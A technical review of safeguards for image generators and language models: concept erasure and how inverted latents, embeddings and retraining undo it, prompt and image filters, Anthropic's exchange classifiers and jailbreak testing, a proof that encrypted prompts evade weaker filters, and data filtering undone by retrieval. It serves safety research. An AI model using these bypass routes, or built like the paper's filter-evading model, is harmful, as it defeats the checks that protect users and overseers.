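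In one test, the unedited generator carried out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, and a model with the concept erased finished the picture. The concept appeared in 62.1% of the finished pictures with UCE, 54.8% with ESD-x and 36.9% with ESD-u, but in only 3.2% with gradient ascent and 6.1% with task vectors. All the models received the same kind of unfinished picture, so the low rates for the last two methods mean it can't have contained enough of the concept for every denoiser to complete it. The models edited with UCE and ESD must have supplied the rest.

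Gradient ascent also damages the denoiser more generally, which could account for part of the gap. A classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52.2% of pictures after gradient ascent and 75.0% after UCE. But damage in that proportion would reduce UCE's 62.1% to about 43%, still far above 3.2%. A more important limitation is that a picture at this early stage shows much less detail than an inverted latent preserves, so the result doesn't establish how much copying there was in the tests by Weng and colleagues.

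The evidence on learned embeddings is stronger. Lu and colleagues fitted embeddings to each erased model. The concept returned in 71.2% of pictures from the model erased with UCE, 65.9% with ESD-x and 0.6% with gradient ascent. An embedding is far too small to store a whole picture, so the denoiser has to provide most of the detail.

In another test, each model filled in the covered part of a picture. A classifier given the whole picture recognised the concept in 69.1% of cases with UCE and 61.7% with gradient ascent, although the model edited by gradient ascent can hardly draw the concept. The classifier apparently recognised it from the part that was never covered, so a high score on this test does not necessarily mean that the model retains the concept.

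Lu and colleagues also tested the models without supplying a picture, by adding extra random noise during generation. The erased concept returned in 21.9% of cases with UCE, 30.7% with ESD-x and 27.7% with ESD-u, compared with 1% to 4.4% with ordinary prompts. Random noise contains no airplane, so these models must still have been able to draw one. The rates overstate how often the concept returns, because the team kept the best of several attempts. Two standard schedulers that add some noise at each step also produced the concept in 13% to 21% of cases, compared with close to zero for a scheduler that adds none. An operator could therefore weaken the erasure by changing the scheduler, a separate component that people may not think of as part of the safeguard.

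Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, examined edited denoisers with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once. They identified features that respond to a concept in the original denoiser, mostly ones whose response weakens after the edit, and strengthened them again during generation. Cats returned in 74% of pictures with ESD-x and 76% with UCE. Applying the same strengths to randomly chosen features brought back no cats, so the cats did not return simply because the model was disturbed.

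This test has a similar problem to the inverted latents, because Shi and colleagues took the features and their strengths from the original model. They acknowledge that the edited denoiser may be building a cat from the information they supply. But the same procedure brought back cats in only 10% of pictures with ESD-u, so that information isn't always enough, and the result also depends on what the edit left intact.

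The outcome also varied widely by concept. Bicycles returned in every picture with ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE, while Monet's style never returned. For each concept and method, these figures come from the more successful of two versions of the test. Some of the pictures the detector counted showed only textures or parts of the concept.

This evidence suggests that ESD and UCE mostly steer the denoiser away from a concept it can still draw. More destructive methods exist, but they do more damage to the generator's ordinary abilities. Weng and colleagues tested Receler and found that it is also vulnerable, though less so, to embeddings prepared with access to the model. Lu and colleagues did not test Receler, so it is less clear whether it removes more of a concept than ESD and UCE do.

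### Safeguards after further training

If the ability to draw a concept survives an edit, later training may bring the concept back. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) found that a little further training aimed at an erased concept restored it in models edited with ESD and UCE.

Companies also retrain generators for ordinary reasons, such as a new visual style or language. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, tested whether safeguards survive when the new training data are harmless. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with safeguards against unsafe content and trained each on about 5,000 captioned pictures. Some versions learned from everyday photographs with English captions. Others learned from captions in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi, or from artistic or medical images. The team then gave each model harmful prompts and calculated a robustness score,

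R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the change in the share of unsafe pictures after the new training. A score of 0.5 means no change, and a lower score means that the model became less safe.

After full retraining on everyday photographs, UCE scored 0.942 and ESD 0.684, so by this formula both became slightly safer. After training on other languages, UCE scored between 0.506 and 0.677, depending on the language, and ESD between 0.227 and 0.398. The pattern was similar in newer generators, including Flux, where UCE averaged 0.630 across the four languages and ESD 0.315. AdvUnlearn scored only 0.159 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, even after retraining on everyday photographs.

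The formula gives low scores even for small increases in the share of unsafe pictures, though Alam and colleagues describe these scores as a collapse of safety. Their definition of safety expresses that share as a percentage. If the same percentage goes into Δ, ESD's score of 0.227 after training on Arabic captions corresponds to an increase of only 1.2 percentage points, from about 6.4% to 7.6%. AdvUnlearn's 0.159 corresponds to an increase of 1.7 points, and even ESD's worst score, 0.020 on adversarial prompts, corresponds to an increase of 3.9 points.

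They also report that reapplying ESD after the everyday photographs restored 81% of its original safety level, but ESD's score of 0.684 implies that it had lost no safety. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the size of the effect.

The usual quality checks would not reveal a loss of safety. After retraining on everyday photographs, FID improved for every method in the comparison, and nearly all of them also matched prompts better. Retesting with harmful prompts after each update would catch the problem, but the operator would need to know that the generator contains a safeguard.

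### Removing the object from the latent during generation

Weng and colleagues propose a repair for inverted latents called IRECE, which leaves the weights alone and acts while the generator is running. At one step, it uses the cross-attention layers to find the parts of the latent that respond to the erased object's name. It then replaces those parts with fresh noise:

new x = (1 − M)x + Mξ

Here x is the latent, ξ is random noise, and M is a map that is 1 where the response exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere. The erased denoiser then finishes the picture, filling the gap with background or something else. If IRECE acts too early, it disrupts the whole composition, and if it acts too late, the object may remain visible. A low threshold removes things next to the object, and a high one can miss parts of it.

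With access and an empty prompt, IRECE reduced the rate of reappearance from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. Because IRECE destroys information in the latent, drops this large are further evidence that the latent had been supplying much of the object. The objects that remain may come from parts that the map missed, or from the denoiser filling the gap with something plausible. Running IRECE on the unedited generator would show how much the erasure itself contributes to the improvement.

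Much still gets through. These are the rates for some of the objects after IRECE, again with access and an empty prompt:

| Object | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 62.7% | 82.0% | 74.7% |
| Cat | 42.0% | 71.3% | 50.7% |
| Dog | 40.7% | 70.7% | 46.7% |
| Airplane | 24.0% | 37.3% | 26.7% |
| Truck | 9.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |

Automobiles were also the hardest object to suppress with text prompts, perhaps because they vary so much in appearance. The gains were smaller when the prompt named the object and the team had prepared the latent without access. In that case the rate fell from 39.5% to 32.1% for ESD, from 34.7% to 25.7% for UCE and from 28.0% to 21.1% for Receler. Each reduced rate was still higher than the same method's rate for text alone. Weng and colleagues tested IRECE only on inverted latents, so its effect on learned embeddings is unknown.

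Like an edited encoder, IRECE suits a company that runs the generator on its own servers. But for latents prepared without access, it uses the original denoiser to locate the object, so the company would have to keep a copy of the model that can still draw everything it wanted to erase.

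## Filters placed before and after the generator

An operator can also check the generator's inputs and outputs without changing its weights. Usually, a prompt filter rejects forbidden requests, the generator produces images for the rest, and an image checker screens each image before the user sees it.

A prompt filter has no text to check when a user supplies an inverted latent with an empty prompt, the input that most often brought erased objects back. The image checker runs on the generator's output, so it checks each image regardless of the input that produced it.

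How well the checks work together depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose that every forbidden request would lead to a forbidden picture, that the filter misses 5% of these requests, and that the checker misses 10% of these pictures. If the mistakes are unrelated, 0.5% of the requests succeed. If the checker also misses every picture that results from the filter's misses, 5% succeed, the same as with the filter alone.

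### The checker distributed with Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's training images included adult material. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* warns that the model is "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". One such mechanism was an image checker, whose weights are dated 20 August 2022 in the upload history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*.

According to Hugging Face's *Load pipelines*, the checker compares each finished picture with a fixed list of forbidden concepts. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the Hugging Face user natolambert proposed explaining in the model card that the comparison uses CLIP's vector space and that the developers set each concept's weight by hand. The developers kept the concepts hidden to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. This is weak protection in an open release, because everyone who downloads the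 complete pipeline also receives the checker and can study it.

If someone loads the pipeline without the checker, the software displays a warning from Hugging Face, which strongly recommends keeping the checker on in all public-facing uses and turning it off only to analyse the network or audit its results. Nobody can enforce this advice on a private computer, so the checker fails Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof when it runs on one.

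The built-in checker also had a high false positive rate, so *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), a paper on steering the generator away from inappropriate pictures, used other classifiers for its measurements. The paper still describes the checker as suitable for warning users and withholding doubtful pictures, where a false alarm matters less.

### Separate models for filtering and drawing

A prompt filter learns to classify text as allowed or forbidden, while a generator learns to turn text into pictures. They are usually different models, and the filter is often much smaller. Li, Wang and Wang (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that a filter can accept a prompt that the generator still turns into a forbidden picture, because the two models have different objectives and internal representations.

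The mismatch also affects ordinary requests. A filter might reject "a nude lipstick on a marble table" because of the word "nude", although the generator would draw cosmetics.

The right decision for a prompt filter also depends on the generator. In *InGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same set of pornographic prompts to five recent open generators. The share of prompts that produced pornographic pictures ranged from 30.5% in FLUX.2-klein to 76.9% in HunyuanImage-2.1. A filter that blocked all these prompts would therefore block many that FLUX.2-klein would have answered with an acceptable picture. An operator may want to refuse such requests anyway, but a prompt filter on its own can't predict which pictures will be unsafe.

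### InGuard: checks inside the generator

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba designed InGuard to use the generator's internal representations at three stages, without changing the generator's weights.

Before generation, a small network uses the text encoder's vectors, which also guide the picture, to rate each prompt for pornography, gore and five restricted characters, such as SpongeBob SquarePants. It has 5.8 to 15.8 million weights, depending on the generator, while mE5, a separate text classifier, has 282 million. The small network still rated pornography correctly for 93.0% to 93.8% of prompts, compared with 90.7% for mE5, and raised fewer false alarms.

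InGuard rejects prompts with high grades for pornography or gore and passes harmless ones through unchanged. For other risky prompts, it alters the vectors in the hope of producing a safe picture. It calculates a cleaned version p̂ of each word's vector p by removing the directions that correspond to forbidden concepts, then blends the two:

new p = (1 − γ)p + γp̂

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for words that seem to contribute more to the risk. InGuard estimates each word's contribution by replacing the word and encoding the prompt again. Among flagged prompts that would otherwise have led to an unsafe picture, this step produced a safe one 67.6% of the time in FLUX.2-klein but only 29.9% in HunyuanImage-2.1.

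A detector then checks for remaining problems about halfway through generation. The latent is still noisy at this point, but the denoiser's latest prediction gives an estimate of the finished latent:

estimate = x + (1 − t)v

Here x is the current latent, t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished latent, and v is the direction of change that the denoiser predicts. If the detector finds forbidden content in the estimate, generation stops, which saves 50% to 56% of the denoising steps for that request. The detector was slightly less accurate than a similar classifier examining finished pictures. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points lower.

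The team compared InGuard with a conventional arrangement that used mE5 before the generator and an image classifier after it, on 10,000 test prompts:

| Generator | Safe, no filter | Safe, conventional | Safe, InGuard | Harmless requests disturbed, conventional | Harmless requests disturbed, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
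| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

InGuard's safety rates, between 97.9% and 98.8%, cover all requests, including harmless ones, and count a rejected request as safe, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. The rates also make the remaining risk look smaller than it is, because about half the requests would have produced safe pictures without any filter. With Z-Image-Turbo, unsafe pictures fell from 49.0% of requests to 1.8%, so roughly one in 28 of the unsafe pictures remained.

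InGuard's main advantage is that it disturbs fewer harmless requests, since its safety rate is almost the same as the conventional arrangement's in four of the five generators. A request counts as disturbed if the system blocks it or noticeably changes the content of the picture. The measure leaves out risky prompts that would have led to safe pictures, which are the requests a filter is most likely to refuse unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues also set InGuard's rejection thresholds separately for each generator but used the same thresholds throughout for the conventional text filter, so some of the difference may come from tuning.

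The training and test prompts came from the same procedure but used different source pictures. Wang and colleagues leave improving resistance to deliberate rewording for future work. The halfway detector could in principle also catch forbidden content that arrives through an inverted latent, but they tested InGuard only with text.

### GuardPaint: repairs during generation

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) is designed to repair unsafe images instead of blocking them. At selected steps, the system decodes the current latent into an image and passes it to an auditor, a classifier trained to recognise nudity and violence. If the auditor detects either, it marks the unsafe region, and a second image generator redraws that region in five ways. The system inserts the best repair into the latent and continues generating.

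The auditor scores each repair by

u = B × max(S − S₀ − 0.01, 0)

where S is the safety score of the repaired picture, S₀ is the score of the original, and B is the auditor's confidence that the repair has suppressed the unsafe content. A repair scores zero if it looks too poor or no longer fits the prompt. The system accepts the highest-scoring repair, provided that its score is above zero.

This rule requires a repair to improve the picture, but not to make it safe. A repair that raises the safety score by slightly more than 0.01 can be selected even if the picture still breaks the policy. If no repair scores above zero, generation continues with the original picture, even though the auditor flagged it. This protects harmless pictures from bad repairs after a false alarm, but it also lets through unsafe pictures that GuardPaint can't fix. An operator could add an image checker at the end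 to reject them.

The same auditor triggers the repairs and judges them, so a mistake can affect both decisions. It classified 88% of test pictures correctly, including 97% of the safe ones but only 78% of those showing nudity. It missed the other 22% of nude pictures, but fewer may escape repair because a separate risk score can also trigger a repair. Dhoot and colleagues report fewer successful attacks on four generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Flux.1-dev.

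GuardPaint acts later than InGuard. Dhoot and colleagues found that recognisable shapes typically appear in the decoded latent after 70% to 80% of the process, and that it is mostly noise before then. InGuard avoids much of this problem by checking an estimate of the finished latent. For a harmless picture, GuardPaint normally adds one run of the auditor at each selected step. If the auditor raises an alarm, GuardPaint adds five redrawings and five more auditor runs for every unsafe region.

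### Judging a reply together with its request

Chatbots can use the same arrangement, with one classifier for requests and another for replies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a system from Anthropic. The system increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

A reply can be hard to judge without its request. "Yes, two of them, every four hours" could be good or dangerous medical advice, depending on the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers exploited this by getting the model to answer in terms that looked harmless on their own. The testers also got forbidden requests past the request classifier by spreading them across longer texts. These requests often became recognisable only once the model began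 to answer.

The new system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates the request and the reply together. It checks the request first, then rechecks the whole exchange as the model generates the reply, so it can stop the reply partway through.

Checking every reply with a larger classifier increased the system's compute use, and the team reduced it in two steps. They first added a lightweight classifier that examines every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a more accurate one. The lightweight classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, so it can raise many false alarms without affecting users.

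They then replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the internal values that the chatbot computes anyway while writing its reply. By their estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the separate classifier, and the final score combines both:

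final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the separate classifier agreed less about which attempts were suspicious than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore helped more than combining two classifiers, as one would expect if the probe and the classifier share fewer mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to find a jailbreak (a way past the safeguards) that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a weakness as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each scored on a rubric as at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table lists computation relative to the older design with separate classifiers.

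| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

If Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design cost as much as the 2025 original, the final system would add less than 1% to the cost of running the chatbot. The reduction in refusals is much less clear than the reduction in cost. Based on a month of real traffic from December 2025, the final system would refuse 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The two-stage version without a probe refused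 slightly fewer requests than the final system.

The small number of weaknesses limits the evidence on robustness. The rate for the exchange classifier is less than half that for separate classifiers, but a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the two were equally robust. The systems also guarded different chatbots, and the team changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

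The time testers needed supports the same conclusion. With the separate classifiers in place, they found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. With the exchange classifier, they found one, after 100 hours. They found none for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. They did not find one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the reward programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

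These figures apply to text answers about a few kinds of weapon, and checks on tool calls involve other problems. A prohibition on a more common subject would probably cause more refusals, because more ordinary conversations would come close to it.

### A proof that some prompts can get past any weaker filter

Prompt filters usually need far less computation than the models they guard. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no such filter can catch every harmful prompt.

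The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a chosen amount of computation to solve. Rivest and colleagues proposed one in 1996 whose solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

Here r is a random number, n is the product of two large primes p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who doesn't know p and q has to start with r and square t times, taking the remainder each time, so a larger t makes the puzzle harder. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

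For example, if r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77 (7 × 11), squaring ten times gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator instead divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the creator still needs very little time, while everyone else has to do all the squarings.

Ball and colleagues use the solution to a puzzle as the key to an encrypted request, which they disguise as an ordinary prompt. The guarded model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter doesn't. They prove that for any source G of harmless prompts with enough variety, there is another source G′ and a model M′ such that M′ produces harmful output when given prompts from G′, yet no filter much faster than M′ can distinguish those prompts from the ones in G. A filter that accepts 99% of the harmless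 prompts must therefore also accept about 99% of the harmful ones, and it could stop the harmful ones only by refusing nearly all prompts.

This result assumes that nobody can solve the puzzle much faster without knowing the primes. A quantum computer could break this puzzle, but researchers have since built others on a mathematical problem that may resist quantum computers.

Further theorems show that even a filter with more computing time than the model can fail if the model shares a secret key with a malicious user, or publishes a key that such users can use to encrypt their requests. These results need only standard assumptions about encryption, but the model must be designed to cooperate with the attacker. A similar argument applies to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, as long as they make only certain kinds of edits.

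Ball and colleagues construct a model and a standard of harm for which no efficient output checker can separate the model's harmful outputs from its harmless ones. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. People can usually recognise a nude picture, so the theorem is a weaker warning about image generators. It is more relevant to outputs such as a complicated business plan, whose harm may become clear only after somebody carries it out.

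### The theorem and ordinary use

The theorem proves that certain models exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. That model has to recover the hidden message, solve the puzzle and act on the result. The proof doesn't show that any chatbot or image generator in use does this, or that ordinary training would produce one that does. It also gives no estimate of how often a filter fails on the requests people send. Anthropic's measurements address that more directly, but they can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried.

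Ball and colleagues reply that flaws that look artificial have caused real losses before. They cite a weakness in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that many had considered a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. The example is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, though it doesn't make this construction more likely to appear in practice.

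The main theorem also applies only to filters that examine the prompt. Once M′ recovers the hidden request, it answers as an ordinary model would, so a checker that reads the answer might recognise it as harmful. This supports Anthropic's decision to keep judging the exchange while the model writes, although a model could also disguise its answer.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't ensure safety. Their main theorem doesn't rule out InGuard and Anthropic's probe, which have this access, but it doesn't show that they would work on a model like M′ either. Access to the internals also ties a filter to one model. Anthropic's probe uses the internal values of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt InGuard's classifiers to each generator. An operator who replaces the generator would have to retrain these filters, but could keep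 a separate image checker if it still recognises forbidden content in the new generator's pictures.

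## Knowledge removed from a language model and supplied again by retrieval

Filters around a chatbot offer little protection once its developer publishes the weights, and a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo the model's trained refusals. Some developers therefore remove a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. But a language model can also answer from text in its prompt, and retrieval-augmented generation adds text to the prompt for every question.

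### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to measure how well filtering the training data keeps knowledge out of a model. As a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons, they chose biology facts that are fairly harmless in themselves, and they designed a two-stage filter to remove documents about those facts.

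The first stage checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model extracted from papers on the subject. Over 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. In the second stage, a classifier checks the rest and removes those that seem to be about the subject. In a test on papers and web pages, the list flagged 98% of the documents on the subject, but 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else, so the classifier's main job is to keep harmless documents from being removed. The two stages together took less than 1% as much computation as training.

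Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One model received the unfiltered data. Another received data from a "strong" filter, which skips the classifier and removes every document that the list flags, about 8% to 9% of the total. A "weak" filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens but uses both stages for the last 50 billion, which include more scientific text. In that last part, the weak filter removed 5.0% of the documents and the strong filter removed 9.4%.

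The *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page by EleutherAI, the non-profit group that released the models, lists their scores on two versions of a test about the subject. The first is multiple choice with four answers. In the second, the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. Guessing scores 25% on both. The last column is the average score on four tests of general ability.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General ability |
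|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

When the models rated each answer separately, the strong filter reduced the score to chance. On multiple choice, both filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. Clues in the answer choices may explain the difference. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark, and some clues may remain even though the team removed 405 questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

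The team also checked whether the filtered models were just less used to multiple-choice questions. After training on almost 99,000 such questions from other subjects, the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model each improved by about two percentage points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

A bigger limitation is that the unfiltered model didn't know the subject well either, so the experiment can't show how thoroughly filtering would keep the subject from a model that would otherwise have mastered it. Evidence from other studies is mixed. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, which reduced their model's advantage over guessing by a third. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data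 Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

Companies have begun to filter the training data of much larger models, but they publish few details. OpenAI filtered the data for an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The AI company Moonshot said it had filtered the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to curb the model's hacking ability. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, called the results on Moonshot's private tests "pretty weak". The filtering may have had so little effect because hacking relies heavily on general programming ability.

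Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing facts than for changing behavior. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. They suggest that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to insult someone.

### Further training on the removed subject

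The team tested whether the knowledge would come back by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers about the subject. The scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't raise them. Filtering thus held up better than ESD and UCE did in image generators, probably because the filtered language models had never learned most of the facts.

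O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good documents to be harder to obtain than computing power. The documents and questions they used had cost their creators over $200,000, and a collection with truly dangerous information might be even harder to assemble.

They also added false documents about the subject to the training data, hoping to make it harder to relearn. This slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but it often raised the filtered models' scores before any relearning. The team suspects that even false text about biology made the models better at using clues in the questions.

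### The same questions with and without a passage

For the next test, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts of papers on the subject. The team asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models answered the questions once without the abstract ("closed-book") and once with it in the prompt ("open-book").

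Filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the paper for a wider audience, suggests that the small remaining gap may come from background knowledge, which helps a model use a passage.

The tests that gave inverted latents to image generators did not include a similar comparison with a model that had never learned the erased object. The filtered language model had seen few documents on the subject and could barely answer the questions without the abstracts, so its correct open-book answers must come mostly from them. These answers are evidence that the model can use text about the subject, not that it retained the facts.

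EleutherAI describes the open-book test as retrieval-augmented generation with perfect retrieval. A real retriever sometimes misses the right passage. If it finds the passage for a share *q* of the questions, and the model does no better than in the closed-book test on the rest, its accuracy is

*q* × open-book accuracy + (1 − *q*) × closed-book accuracy

Filtering mainly lowers a model's accuracy when it answers without the relevant passage, so it matters less the more often the retriever finds that passage. Suppose a filtered and an unfiltered model both score 90% with the passage, but without it the unfiltered model scores 45% and the filtered one 25%. Without retrieval, filtering lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points. The difference falls to 10 points if the retriever finds the passage for half the questions, and to 2 points if it finds it for 90% of them. Someone who installs a better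 search engine therefore weakens the safeguard without changing the model.

Developers are also training models to rely more on search. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a method that inserts search queries and their results into the training documents, so that the model learns to search from the beginning. With search, the resulting model beat two open models with 3 billion weights that had no search and had taken orders of magnitude more computation to train. If a developer filtered the original documents but not the inserted search results, the removed material could re-enter the training data through those results.

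### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of a subject instead of withholding the facts. The developer adds small sets of weights to several layers of a finished model and trains them on both harmless text and text on the forbidden subject. The training aims to keep the model's internal values the same for harmless text and to turn them at a right angle to their old values for forbidden text. SafeText treats the vectors of unsafe prompts the same way. The later layers then receive scrambled information whenever the subject comes up. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a version that adds disturbances during training to bring out the forbidden answers, so that the model learns to withstand such disturbances.

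Circuit breaking lowered the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score from 43.0% to 29.5%, a larger drop than either filter produced. It can also block a fact in the prompt, because the model has to process the passage to use it. Filtered models with circuit breaking did poorly even on open-book questions. Filtering alone had not prevented correct answers there, so the poor performance must come from circuit breaking.

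But further training on encyclopedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models, quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. The table shows whether each safeguard blocked correct answers. "Probably" marks an inference from the other results.

| Source of the answer | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| A passage in the prompt | No | Probably | Yes |
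| The weights, after ordinary further training | Mostly | No | Probably |
| The weights, after further training on the subject | Partly | No | Partly |
| A passage, after further training on the subject | No | No | No |

The two safeguards complement each other, but no tested combination withstood further training on the subject together with a supplied passage.

Ordinary further training might be enough to cause the same failure, because it disables circuit breaking, and filtering doesn't stop a model from using passages it is given. A company could therefore download a model with both safeguards, train it on harmless company documents and connect a search engine, without realising that the model can now answer questions about the forbidden subject. Repeating the open-book test after training the model on encyclopedia articles would show whether this happens.

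### The argument that removal is never enough

A year before these experiments, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argued in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model's weights, can't by itself keep the model from using that knowledge. Exact unlearning produces a model indistinguishable from one that never saw the data.

Shumailov and colleagues reason that no method can remove more than exact unlearning does. If the prompt can restore the knowledge even then, every other method must have the same weakness. They write this as

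M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

With a suitable prompt, a model that has undergone unlearning answers a request about the removed subject roughly as the original model did.

The paper gives the example of a model that has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer then removes everything about tigers. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can describe a big, striped cat and ask about it. Removing those features as well would damage the model's answers about zebras.

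In this example, the prompt supplies only a definition and the model works out the rest. The open-book test supports the argument only for the easier case, in which the abstracts given to the model contain the answers. It doesn't show whether a filtered model could reconstruct a dangerous procedure from ordinary science, though better reasoning would make that more likely.

Shumailov and colleagues limit their argument to unlearning as a way of regulating content, and leave out its original purpose of letting people withdraw their personal data from a model. A promise to remove someone's data concerns what the model learned from that data, and a developer can keep it with exact unlearning. Keeping a promise that a product will never explain a certain subject also depends on the prompt, the documents and the tools.

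They conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. Removal is still useful alongside these filters because it limits the damage when they make mistakes, even though a filter that catches forbidden answers drawn from documents should also catch those drawn from the weights. When the weights are published, removal may be one of the few safeguards that remain.

### How much help a model adds to a document

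O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote to their 2025 paper that if a model can find harmful information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model probably offers limited extra help. This fairly describes their open-book test. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so a correct answer gives the user little that reading the abstract wouldn't.

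O'Brien later changed his mind, writing in the autumn of 2026 that he had relied too much on his experience with the chatbots of summer 2025. He knows how to program, yet he gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Besides quoting a document, an agent can compare it with hundreds of others or carry out the steps it describes. O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient for open-weight models. He wants developers to invest in methods that also prevent a model from reasoning about a subject when it appears in the prompt, and that survive further training.

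His example doesn't fully settle the matter, because his agents learned programming in training, while a filtered model would have to learn the subject from the documents it reads. Researchers could test this by giving three groups of people the same documents and the same harmless but difficult task. One group would work alone, one with a filtered model and one with an unfiltered model. If the filtered model helped almost as much as the unfiltered one, removing the knowledge would offer little protection once the documents were available.

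### Restricted document stores

O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a company that keeps its weights private could use a filtered model's ability to learn from documents. It could leave the dangerous subject out of the training data, keep documents about it in a separate store, and let the model search that store only when answering trusted users, such as scientists with a legitimate need. Everyone else would use the same model without access to the store.

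Moving the knowledge from the model to a retrieval store would replace a prohibition the model has to follow with a permission check outside the model. If the store checks the user's account before every search, a cleverly worded prompt can't give an unauthorized user access. The company could also withdraw someone's access or delete a document without retraining the model.

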